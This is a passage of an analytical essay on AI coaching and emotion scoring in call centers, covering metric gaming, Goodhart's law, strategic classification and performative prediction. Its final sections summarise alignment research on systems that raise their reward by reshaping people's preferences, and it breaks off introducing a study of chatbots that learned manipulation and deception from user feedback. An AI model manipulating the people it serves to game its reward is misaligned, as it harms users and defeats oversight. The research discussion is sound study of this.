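Employers scored friendliness long before they had AI. Hochschild reports that in 1982, cashiers at six Winn-Dixie supermarkets in Florida wore dollar bills pinned to their uniforms. A customer who didn't get a friendly greeting and a sincere thank-you was supposed to get a dollar, and a cashier who gave away too many could expect a lecture. The Bristol Cable (2016) described call-center workers with targets for mentioning the weather or the day of the week. Another firm based bonuses partly on "personality" but had no clear way to rate it, so workers competed to please their bosses. Software that applies one definition to everyone might well be fairer than that.

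Coaching software also monitors far more of the work than human supervisors can. Delta had twenty-nine supervisors for about 2,000 flight attendants in Atlanta. They relied heavily on passengers' letters, which went into personnel files, and on plainclothes supervisors who occasionally took a flight. An attendant who was short with a passenger would usually get away with it. When software scores every call, the employer can monitor all of a worker's calls without relying on customers to complain.

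Corrections also come sooner. A passenger's letter reached the flight attendant after the flight, and she could argue about what had happened. A live prompt arrives within seconds and can change the conversation. Suppose a worker goes quiet to let a grieving caller collect himself, and the software, which detects only a long silence, prompts her to speak. If she obeys, neither she nor her supervisor will find out whether waiting would have worked.

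Some systems also try to infer what people feel. Delta could ask for a sincere smile, but it had no way to measure sincerity. For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed fifteen US workers about software that estimates emotions from signals such as faces, voices and text. The workers felt it deeply violated their privacy. Roemmich and colleagues argue for a right to emotional privacy, which would protect information about what a person feels even where the employer may legitimately observe what she does.

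They also found that workers might fake the expected emotions to hide their real ones from their employer. Workers would then be doing emotional labor for their employer as well as for customers. A call-center worker who has had bad news from home already has to sound cheerful for customers. If software also estimates her mood, she may have to seem cheerful for her manager too, even between calls, when she could once have let her face or voice show how she felt.

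Fifteen interviews can't show how common these fears are, and the fears don't apply equally to every product. NICE's empathy gauge covers what workers say, whereas Cogito's well-being score estimates how they are doing. A considerate manager could use that estimate to give someone a break, but a less considerate one could use it to find out who is unhappy. Even a wrong estimate could harm a worker, because she would have to explain a mood she wasn't in. European Union law now restricts such emotion recognition at work.

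### Playing along

Control from above helps explain why workers comply, but many work harder than compliance requires. The sociologist Michael Burawoy took a job in an American factory in the 1970s, where workers earned bonuses for beating a quota. They called this "making out," and they improvised tools and sped up their machines to do it. Burawoy found himself working hard at the game too, though he knew it was profitable for his employer. He concluded that "consent rather than fear ruled the shop floor." He thought the money couldn't fully explain the workers' devotion. Winning made dull work interesting, and anyone absorbed in winning had stopped asking whether the quota was fair.

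*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) applies this idea to Amazon's warehouses. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities of warehouse workers and interviewed sixteen people from different sites. The workers' scanners track the time between scans and convert it into an hourly rate. In the online discussions, new pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, mentioned a standard of over 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak season.

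Workers had many tricks for raising their rates. One, who put stock on shelves, would scan a single copy of a book and the shelf ten times, then put all ten copies away together. A picker printed barcodes and scanned them where she stood, which saved her from walking to each shelf. She would also choose a big batch of chocolate bars first, to build up her rate before she had to pick popcorn machines. The tricks gave workers some control over the job, but Cheon and Erickson point out that most of them also fit the company's aim of keeping rates high. They call this active consenting-resistance, because the workers deceive the tracking system while accepting the goal it enforces.

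Other tricks helped Amazon less. Workers made seats out of cases of water, and some reportedly used a false location to clock in before they arrived. Cheon and Erickson treat the false clock-ins as a refusal to play at all.

A live empathy gauge would suit this kind of game. A worker who finds that "I understand how frustrating that must be" raises the gauge can try it on the next caller, then look for a phrase that works faster. Her shift passes more quickly and the team's average rises. The company doesn't have to persuade her that the gauge measures empathy. Workers created the games Burawoy described, whereas in gamification the company designs the points and leaderboards.

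But the Amazon interviews fit only part of Burawoy's theory. He thought players stop questioning the rules, but these workers questioned them constantly. They called the metrics unfair, complained that the system made mistakes, and said they wanted managers to treat them as people instead of numbers. They could be dismissed for missing the rate, and one worker said two hours of recorded inactivity meant instant termination. The picker with the printed barcodes said she used tricks because she was worried about her rate. So workers can help a company reach its figures without being fooled about whom the figures serve. Someone who keeps an empathy gauge high may be enjoying herself or protecting her job, and her manager can't tell which from the score.

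### What workers keep for themselves

Critics of Hochschild think she overstated how much employers control people. Bolton and Boyd (2003), who also wrote about airline cabin crew in *Trolley Dolly or Skilled Emotion Manager?*, argue that flight attendants own the means of producing a smile, unlike factory workers, whose employer owns the machines. Each attendant decides whether to perform sincerely or cynically. Workers also manage their emotions for reasons that have little to do with the company, such as following ordinary good manners or the standards of their occupation, and sometimes they give a passenger or a colleague extra kindness as a gift.

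Hochschild's interviews offer some support. After a passenger racially abused her colleague, one flight attendant deliberately tripped and spilled a Bloody Mary on the passenger's white pants suit. Hochschild also heard repeatedly about an attendant who told a businessman to smile and then to hold the smile for fifteen hours.

Researchers had a similar argument about call centers. Fernie and Metcalf compared them to a panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know when a guard is watching, and claimed that supervisors' power had been "rendered perfect." In *Entrapped by the 'electronic panopticon'?*, Bain and Taylor (2000) rejected this, citing a telecommunications call center where employees were finding ways to resist. But in *Work organization, control and the experience of work in call centres*, Taylor, Mulvey and colleagues compared nine kinds of work at two sites and also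 rejected over-optimistic accounts of how much control workers had. Conditions varied too much for either view to fit every call center.

Bolton and Boyd's objection weakens the claim about estrangement. If a worker stays on the line with a lonely caller because she wants to, it would be odd to tell her that her kindness belongs to the company. An AI coach doesn't change that, since it can't make her care or stop her from caring. But it can make that kindness harder to offer if the employer also counts minutes, because the extra time worsens her figures.

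The objection is weaker against the claim about control. Flight attendants who resented the speed-up protested by smiling less broadly, which they could do because nobody was measuring their smiles. A worker who protests through her tone of voice, on a system that scores tone, leaves a record of it on every call. She has less freedom over how she shows her feelings, even if the feelings are as much her own as before.

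### Standards and calmer calls

Employers have a good answer to some of this. They pay for a service, and they are responsible for how their staff treat a widow who calls about a pension. Hochschild herself says that emotional labor is "potentially good" and that no customer wants a surly waitress. If a company couldn't require courtesy or check whether customers were getting it, their treatment would depend on which employee they happened to reach. A full record of calls can also help trainers, as it seems to have done at the European company.

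This justifies standards of conduct, and in some jobs it may justify reviewing every call, but it doesn't justify everything that vendors sell. A customer can reasonably expect a worker to explain a refund politely, and the employer can check that from what she said, without estimating her mood. Winn-Dixie's campaign blurred the distinction between conduct and feeling by asking for a *sincere* thank-you, which no cashier could prove she had given.

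Workers also have their own reasons for wanting calmer calls, and at the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, customers were nicer to workers who had AI suggestions. A Delta instructor appealed to such reasons when she told flight attendants to work on their anger for their own sake, not for the airline's or the passengers'. She had a point, because someone who has learned to let an insult pass may sleep better, even if their employer paid for the training.

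So not every benefit to workers is a disguise for control. But a company that teaches workers to calm angry callers can put off fixing whatever made the callers angry, and it can use the time saved to send each worker more calls. Airlines faced a similar choice when crowded flights made personal service nearly impossible. Unions asked them to hire more attendants, but the airlines kept the smaller crews and still required attendants to smile.

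The strongest part of the sociological argument is about who makes such choices. Workers and customers may benefit from coaching as long as their interests match the employer's. When their interests differ, the employer can usually change the target, the workload or the consequences without asking them. The employer can also choose badly, as the European company may have done when it classed "um" as a fault.

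## The case that everyone ends up serving the score

Economists have long had reasons to doubt that an employer will get the conversations it wants just because it can change the target whenever it likes. The employer hears very few conversations, so it cannot reward the good ones directly. It rewards a score instead and gets more of whatever raises the score. On this view, the employer loses control along with everyone else, and workers, supervisors and directors all end up working to raise a number that none of them cared about for its own sake.

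### Two warnings from the 1970s

In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the bank had chosen. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

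At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart concluded that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Goodhart (2025), in *Goodhart's law*, recalls this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, about a measure that becomes a target, in 1997. Goodhart's version is about a relationship between two things. For example, the relationship between sympathetic phrases and customers' ratings may not hold once somebody rewards the phrases.

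Goodhart adds that authorities who have set a target want to show they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation. In a call center, a team leader whose bonus depends on her team's empathy average has little reason to question a sudden rise, and a vendor hoping to renew its contract has even less. As a result, everyone who could warn the director who bought the system may give her good news instead.

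The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programs, came to a similar conclusion in the same decade. He thought that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, which made the statistic less accurate. They could also raise it in a way that undermined justice, by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he probably hadn't committed.

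An inflated average empathy score misleads the director, but callers suffer only if workers raised their scores by giving worse help.

### Ten units of attention

Workers can give worse help without cheating or slacking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why with a model of a worker who chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. The personal burden of the work depends on the total effort, and pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate multiplied by measured performance. Because the tasks compete for the same effort, a higher bonus for one means the worker gives up more pay by attending to the others. A bonus therefore changes what people work on, and it can also make them work harder.

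An invented example shows how much this can matter. A worker has 10 units of attention for each call. She divides them between real help (h), such as finding out why a refund failed, and scored display (d), meaning the phrases and tone that raise her empathy score. The results are:

Customer value = 3√h + √d

Score = √h + 3√d

The square roots mean that each extra unit of attention adds less than the one before. Most callers like a little sympathy, so display has some value, and real help raises the score slightly.

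To maximize value, the worker shifts attention until one more unit would add the same amount in either place. That happens when h is nine times d, so h = 9 and d = 1. Value is 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, and the score is 3 + 3 × 1 = 6. To maximize the score, she reverses the split to h = 1 and d = 9. Value is then 3 × 1 + 3 = 6, and the score is 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. The score her employer sees rises by two-thirds, while the value to customers falls by 40 percent.

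She could try to make up the loss by working harder. With T units of attention in the same one-to-nine split, value is 6√(T/10), which reaches 10 only when T is about 27.8. She would need nearly three times as much attention to get customers back to where they started. Her score would then be 16.7, and the coaching program would look very successful judged by that score.

Still, raising the score can improve service up to a point. A worker who starts with h = 10 and d = 0 produces a value of 9.5 and a score of 3.2. Moving one unit into display raises both, but moving more lowers the value. A company could therefore run an honest pilot in which scores and service improve together, then attach a bonus that pushes workers past the point where raising the score makes service worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes this general pattern, in which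 a metric that can improve a system becomes useless or harmful when people optimize for it too heavily.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result about a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus for speed, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will work up to some limit without a bonus and don't mind how they divide that time. A contractor on a fixed wage is therefore willing to divide his time as the homeowner asks, but any bonus for speed gives him a reason to put all his effort into speed.

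Empathy scores measure how courteous a worker sounds, so their vendors might reply that courtesy is now measurable. But the quality of her advice usually goes unmeasured, and a bonus tied to the score may simply shift her attention from that to how courteous she sounds.

The argument depends heavily on whether the tasks compete. In the same model, if doing one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task increases both. A worker who listens closely so that she can acknowledge a caller's problem may also find the problem easier to solve. Acknowledging and solving are more likely to compete when callers are waiting and handling time is limited.

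### Getting past the gauge

Software adds another problem, because workers can learn what a scoring rule detects and change that. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with school admissions. The number of books in a home predicts a child's success at school well, but if a school used it to select students, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

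Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Contestant has features x and a true label, which is +1 if someone with those features qualifies and −1 if not. Jury publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) any set of features. Contestant can then change x to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Jury's payoff is the probability that its decision on the altered features matches the true label for the original ones. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2.

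Suppose attentive workers naturally use at least four sympathetic phrases in a call, inattentive workers use three or fewer, and each added phrase takes 0.5 units of effort. If the empathy gauge passes every call with four phrases, an inattentive worker who naturally uses one can pass by adding three, which takes 1.5 units. The employer could anticipate this and require seven. An attentive worker who naturally uses four can still pass with 1.5 units of effort, but an inattentive worker who uses three would need 2 units and doesn't bother, so the gauge now separates the two groups perfectly.

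The drawback of that accuracy is that attentive workers now pad their calls with up to three extra phrases, which customers have to listen to. It may also be unfair. If each phrase took 0.7 units of effort for an attentive worker speaking her second language, three more would take 2.1, and she would fail.

A phrase count is also an easy case. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn a nearly optimal rule when the difficulty of changing a feature has a simple structure, such as the price of extra books. In general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to rules that are only locally best, meaning no small change would improve them. An employer that scores hundreds of speech features without knowing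 how hard each one is for each worker to change shouldn't expect to find the ideal threshold.

Workers may have to keep gaming a score even when the employer has fully allowed for it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyze a scoring model built on honest data and then applied to people who can manipulate it. Suppose each phrase adds 2 points to a worker's score, and adding *a* phrases takes effort equivalent to a²/2 points. She does best by adding two phrases, which raise her score by 4 points for effort equivalent to 2. The employer knows this and deducts 4 points from everyone, so the scores are accurate again and nobody gains from the phrases. But a worker who stops using them would score 4 points too low and avoid only 2 points' worth of effort, so even workers who find the phrases silly keep using them.

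Companies that raise their targets when too many workers reach them may produce a similar result, whatever their reason. Once the target rises, workers no longer gain an advantage by gaming it, but anyone who stops is worse off.

### When a score makes people better

In Hardt and colleagues' game, every change Contestant makes is gaming. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) object that some people respond to a test by learning the material, and ask when a scoring rule can get people to improve instead of gaming it.

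In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, with diminishing returns. The evaluator sees only the features and combines them into a score that never falls when every feature rises. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask how little effort on other actions could replace one unit of effort on the desired action while keeping every feature at least as high. If less than one unit is enough, no such scoring rule can get people to put any effort into the desired action. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the features will get them to put all their effort there.

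Suppose a worker's employer measures only empathy. An hour spent solving problems adds 2 to her empathy score, and an hour spent practicing stock phrases adds 3. She can gain as much from 40 minutes of practicing phrases as from an hour of solving problems, so she practices phrases. Paying her more for each point won't help, because phrases will still add more points per hour.

Suppose the employer also measures how rarely customers call back about the same problem. An hour of real help adds 2 to this measure too, while an hour of discouraging people from calling again adds 3 to it and nothing to empathy. To match an hour of real help on both measures, the worker would need 40 minutes of phrases and 40 minutes of discouraging callers, or 80 minutes in total. Real help is therefore the quickest way to raise both measures, though gaming is still quicker for either one alone. By weighting the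 two measures suitably, the employer can get her to put all her effort into helping.

This is the best theoretical answer to the claim that scoring always ends in gaming, but it depends on the rates. If each trick added 5 to its measure, she could replace an hour of real help with 48 minutes of tricks, and no choice of weights would make the scheme work. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features and that workers respond perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops part of this by allowing for people who don't fully understand the scoring rule or what affects what, who seem more like a new hire watching a gauge.

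### Training on coached calls

If a vendor retrains its model on recent calls to keep up with gaming, it is using calls that the model has already changed. Juan Perdomo and colleagues built a theory of this problem in 2020 and called it performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) survey the work that followed in *Performative Prediction*.

Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed. In performative prediction, a model with settings θ produces a distribution of data, D(θ), when people use it. Its performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), is its average error on that data. A model is performatively stable if no other settings would have a lower average error on the same data, D(θ). It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of any model, with each model measured on the data it would produce.

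A hypothetical model predicts customers' ratings from the words workers use. Before any scoring, calls that include "I understand" get ratings one point higher than other calls, so the vendor gives the phrase a weight of 1. Inattentive workers start to say it, and the gap falls to half a point in the next batch of calls. The vendor retrains the model and lowers the weight to 0.5. Some of those workers then drop the phrase, and the gap rises to 0.75. If the gap always equals 1 minus half the weight, further retraining gives weights of 0.75, 0.625 and so on, settling at two-thirds. The model is then stable because its weight matches the gap in the calls it has influenced.

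Retraining doesn't always settle. If workers reacted twice as strongly, so that the gap equaled 1 minus the whole weight, the vendor would alternate between weights of 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges when the data respond weakly enough to the model, specifically when the sensitivity ε is less than γ/β. Here γ measures how sharply the model's error curves as its settings change, and β measures how much the slope of that error depends on the data.

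Even a stable model may be a poor guide to service. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a company collects there give it no reason to change the model. They also point out that a model can reduce its error by learning about people as they are or by steering them toward behavior that is easier to predict. If every worker reads the same script and every caller gives a 6, a model that always predicts 6 is perfectly accurate. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) warns that choosing a rule purely for accuracy ignores how good the outcomes are.

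An employer therefore can't judge from a vendor's accuracy figures whether coaching has improved its calls. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) found that a model can even pass demanding tests of calibration, which compare its predictions with what happened, while having the highest possible performative risk. The employer would learn more by comparing coached teams with uncoached ones, as researchers did at the European financial company.

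### More measures, more judgment

The usual first remedy is to measure more things. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result supports this if real help raises several measures while each trick raises only one. Many empathy products don't meet that condition, and four gauges are little better than one if they all respond to the same trick. On NICE's panel, for example, a worker who guesses at a mumbled account number instead of asking again can protect two gauges.

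Spreading the weight across several features can still reduce gaming. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, score inflation grows with the square of a feature's weight. A single feature with a weight of 2 inflated the score by 4 points. Two features with a weight of 1 each would inflate it by 2 points in total, if they are equally hard to manipulate. But the employer may lose some accuracy if one feature is a better sign of good service.

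Human reviewers can notice what no gauge measures, such as whether the worker gave the right answer, but they have to review many calls to deter padding. In the phrase-counting example, a pass was worth 2, and an inattentive worker gave up as much as 1.5 to get it. If a reviewer cancels the pass whenever she finds padding, she has to check at least a quarter of the calls to make padding not worthwhile for a worker who gives up the full 1.5. That is 50 of a worker's 200 calls a month, far more than the European company's trainers used to hear. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes adding the risk of an audit to these models. A penalty for padding would reduce the number of checks needed, but it would be harsh, since saying "I understand" isn't an offense.

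Reviewers have their own interests. Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana, where an outside evaluator discovered that companies paid to raise pupils' test scores had taught them the answers to questions on the final test. A call center's reviewers would similarly do a better job if their pay didn't depend on the team's score. Even then, workers may try to please the reviewer, as they did at the firm that based bonuses partly on "personality."

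### What workers are allowed to know

An employer could also hide the scoring rule. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a worker with two tasks who knows better than the employer which is easier. Under a clear rule, the worker concentrates on the easier task. If the employer conceals which task will earn more, a worker who dislikes risk divides effort more evenly. In some settings the employer does better by hiding the rule, but workers' pay becomes less certain.

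Secrecy would help in the ten-unit example. Suppose the worker knows that either help or display counts three times as much as the other, and thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Her best plan is to put 5 units into each, which gives customers a value of 8.9. That is better than the 6 they got when she chased the published score and concentrated on display. But it is less than the 10 they would get if she knew that real help mattered most and her employer rewarded it accordingly, because secrecy also keeps her from concentrating on help.

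Hiding the scoring rule is a particular problem for coaching, because a worker can't improve at something if nobody tells her what it is. Every useful prompt reveals part of the rule. If an alert tells her to acknowledge the caller's frustration and her score rises when she does, she may not be able to tell whether she has learned something about good service or about the score. If the employer removes the prompts and shows only a monthly total, both gaming and learning get harder. Workers also tend to resent criteria they can't see.

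Rules are also hard to keep secret, because outsiders can often work them out from the decisions they produce, as Hardt and colleagues note. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favors insiders. A veteran can tell her friends which phrases work, while a new hire has to guess. Hiding the rule can also make the score less accurate, because the employer then has to predict how workers will respond to their own guesses about it. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) compare a hidden rule with a published one when both allow for gaming. They call the difference in error the "price of opacity" and identify conditions in which it is positive, meaning that the evaluator does better by publishing.

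An employer can avoid part of the dilemma by explaining what good service is and why, while keeping secret which calls a person will review. Workers then learn the aim without knowing when a stock phrase will be enough. This works only if reviewers check whether the aim was met, such as whether the customer got a correct answer, so the employer must again pay people to listen to calls.

### Weaker rewards

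The remedy that follows most directly from Holmstrom and Milgrom is to attach a smaller reward to the score. A small reward does very little harm when the worker already wants to do the job well. In the ten-unit example, suppose the worker cares about helping customers and also gets a bonus for her score. If she cares about both equally, she divides her attention evenly, and value falls from 10 to 8.9. If the bonus matters a tenth as much to her as the customer, she puts about 8.5 units into real help, and value is 9.97.

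If a worker cares only about money, a small bonus distorts her behavior as much as a large one. She has 10 units of effort either way, and she puts 9 of them into display. Weak rewards therefore work best where employers hire people who care about customers and treat those workers well enough that they keep caring.

Companies have often kept incentives weak when they couldn't measure what mattered. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains around 1990, such as McDonald's and Burger King. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentives based on sales or profit. Franchisees also own the restaurant's long-term value, so they have a reason to protect it, whereas an employed manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it.

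Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest grouping tasks by how easy they are to measure. A call center could pay bonuses to workers who take simple orders and a fixed wage to those who take calls about bereavements and disputed bills. The orders team would still have to be polite, but less of its work would depend on judgment that the software can't score.

An employer that cuts the bonus loses some power to make people work harder, which it may not want to give up. It can still give the scores to a trainer, who can use them to find calls worth discussing. Workers have to believe that the company will use the scores only for this. If a manager later uses them to decide who gets the good shifts, workers will have a reason to chase high scores again.

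## The case that the worker becomes part of what the AI optimizes

In the economists' models, workers do most of the adapting. They study the score and change how they talk, while the software changes only when somebody retrains it. AI alignment researchers also worry that a system rewarded for a result that depends on people can improve that result by changing the people, even if nobody intends it to. A program that tries many prompts and keeps the ones that raise its reward will also keep a prompt that works by altering what workers want. The system is then adjusting the workers, just as it might adjust the timing of an alert.

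### Better predictions or more predictable people

A news recommender that is rewarded for predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting its readers better, or by making them more predictable, whether by shifting their interests or driving some of them away. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the second kind of change an auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. Some of these shifts are welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. But the recommender's designers wanted accurate predictions about the readers they had, and their measure also rewards the system for changing those readers.

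Research on performative prediction makes a similar point about accuracy. Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning system would find the second route, improving its metric by changing people. They say an incentive is present if a behavior would raise the system's performance. The incentive is hidden if the system wouldn't learn the behavior more often than chance, however long it trained, and revealed if it would. If an AI coach learns only from the rating of the current call, a prompt today might make a worker more compliant next month, but training never credits the prompt with next month's calls, so the incentive stays hidden.

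To test this protection, Krueger and colleagues built a small game in which an agent either cooperates or defects at each step. After defecting, it gets −1/2 for defecting again and −1 for cooperating. After cooperating, it gets 1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting always earns half a point more at that step, but an agent that always defects gets −1/2 every time, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating means accepting less reward now to create better conditions later, as a recommender would by reshaping its audience. The researchers trained agents to maximize only the current reward, so the right behavior was to defect.

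Basic training almost always produced defectors. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of agents from the strongest fifth. Each agent still learned only from its current payoff, but agents that happened to cooperate created better conditions for themselves. The selection step therefore tended to copy them, and large populations often came to cooperate.

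A coaching vendor could set up the same kind of selection without noticing. Suppose it runs twenty versions of its coach in twenty call centers, and every quarter it scraps the four lowest-scoring versions and copies the four highest-scoring ones. Each version learns only from the current call. But a version whose prompts have slowly made workers more compliant, or have driven out the ones who argue, will have higher scores. The vendor will copy that version, even though nobody at the company asked for compliant workers.

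Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing readers an article increased their interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Adding the selection step made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Only fairly capable systems, those that were right more than 60 percent of the time, produced this extra shift. Because the researchers built the effects on readers into the simulation, it doesn't measure how impressionable real readers are. It shows only that a change in training can make a system exploit those effects more.

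The proposed remedy is to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that none benefits from the changes it has made. A vendor could do this by moving each version of its coach to a different call center before comparing results. Rotation removed most of the unwanted behavior in the small game, but it didn't work well in the news simulation. Hiding the incentive this way is different from ordering a system to keep people as they are, which might lead a coach to discourage a worker from changing her mind even when she had good reasons to.

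### When the judge changes

Asking people whether they are satisfied can fail when the system influences their answers, though it might seem safer than relying on clicks, which are a crude measure. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

Suppose an employer wants workers to be proud of their calls, and rewards an AI coach according to how workers rate their own calls out of ten. One worker currently rates her helpful calls 8 and her scripted calls 3. After months of the coach's prompts, she would rate helpful calls 5 and scripted calls 9. If the coach is rewarded for her later ratings, it scores 9 by changing her standards so that she prefers scripted calls, and 8 by leaving her standards alone and supporting her helpful calls. The coach therefore does better by changing her standards, even though she would originally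 have rated the resulting calls 3.

The usual mathematical model of such a system, a Markov decision process, has a set of possible situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead to new situations, and a reward function R. The system chooses actions to maximize the expected total of R over some number of steps, H, called its horizon. R itself never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's changing standards to get a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

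M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of situations, such as the calls waiting and the problems they concern.
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in. Each one, θ, covers whatever affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions, here the prompts the coach can give or withhold.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the next situation is s′ and her next state of mind is θ′, given the present ones and the action a.
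- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value she puts on that step when her state of mind is θ.

In the example, Θ has two members, "before" and "after." R_before scores a helpful call 8 and a scripted one 3, while R_after scores them 5 and 9.

Engineers who assume fixed preferences leave θ out of the model, but each rating still comes from the worker in whatever state of mind she is in that day. A system that adds up the ratings as they arrive is therefore maximizing

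R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … up to step H,

where θ can differ at every step and the system's own actions help determine it. Ratings may rise because the calls got better or because her standards moved. Training rewards both equally.

Changing her standards raises the coach's total only if the period is long enough. Suppose there is one rating a month, and her standards change after three months of scripted calls, each rated 3. Over a year, a coach that changes her collects 3 × 3 + 9 × 9 = 90 points, while one that leaves her alone collects 12 × 8 = 96. Over two years, the totals are 3 × 3 + 21 × 9 = 198 and 24 × 8 = 192. The two coaches are level at eighteen months, and the one that changes her is ahead after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two sets of standards and no way back. If the average rating after the change can be higher than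 the best average without it, a system that adds up ratings as they arrive will score higher by making the change over a long enough horizon.

If a vendor judges its coach over short periods, it removes slow kinds of influence but can encourage quick ones. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets attention now but loses readers' trust later. In a call center, a coach that is scored at the end of each call may favor a soothing phrase that persuades a customer to hang up before anyone has found the missing refund. If the coach were scored over a month, the customer's second, angrier call would count against the phrase.

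### Whose standards should count

A designer who doesn't want to add up ratings as they arrive needs another rule for which standards count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, each a possible definition of alignment.

| Rule | Standards that judge the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards influence that raises later ratings |
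| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Ignores all her earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | Those she started with | Can lock her into them, even if she has good reason to change |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her develop further, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
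| Myopic reward | Those she has now, one step at a time | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody declares correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | All the standards she could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Initial reward can preserve a worker's bad habits, although it seems to be the obvious way to protect her because a scripted call is worth only 3 by her first standards. A new hire's previous managers may have praised her for getting rid of callers quickly, and a coach that optimizes for her first standards would help her keep doing it. Initial reward can even push people away from the standards it uses. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet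 but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that maximizes his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.

The last rule in the table is the most cautious. A plan passes if it scores at least as high as having no system under every set of standards the person could come to have. The designer then picks a passing plan that can't be improved under some standards without scoring lower under others. The scripted plan fails because it scores 3 by the worker's first standards, while her calls without the coach would score 8. A coach that only found policy documents faster would pass if it raised the score of her helpful calls from 8 to 9 by her first standards and from 5 to 6 by her later ones. This plan resembles the help that newcomers got at the European financial company.

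Carroll and colleagues find that all eight rules either risk rewarding influence that people wouldn't want or are so cautious that the system may have to do nothing. They use tiny examples and assume the designer already knows how a person's standards will change. Real designers don't know this, so choosing a rule is even harder for them.

The numbers alone can't show whether the coach's influence is good or bad. With only the labels changed, the same example could describe a worker who starts out rating brusque calls 8 and patient calls 3, and ends up rating them 5 and 9. The mathematics is identical, but most people would now call the coach a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues note that tutoring and therapy programs exist partly to influence people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that fitting a system to a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent her longer-term commitments.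 It suggests borrowing models from economics and political science that give preferences several layers. A designer could then represent a worker who finds the script easy but wishes she didn't rely on it, though somebody would still have to decide which layer should take priority.

Most employers, though, reward a coach for sales, call length or customers' ratings, not for how workers rate their own calls. The worker's standards are then part of the situation, like the length of the queue, and changing them raises the coach's reward whenever it improves those figures. A worker who has come to like the script, for example, will follow it without reminders. This case is mathematically simpler because the employer's goal can stay the same throughout, but the worker's view of a good call has no weight in the reward.

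### Chatbots that learned to please

Experiments on chatbots have shown that training can produce such strategies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, talk to simulated users played by other language models. They repeatedly trained it toward replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

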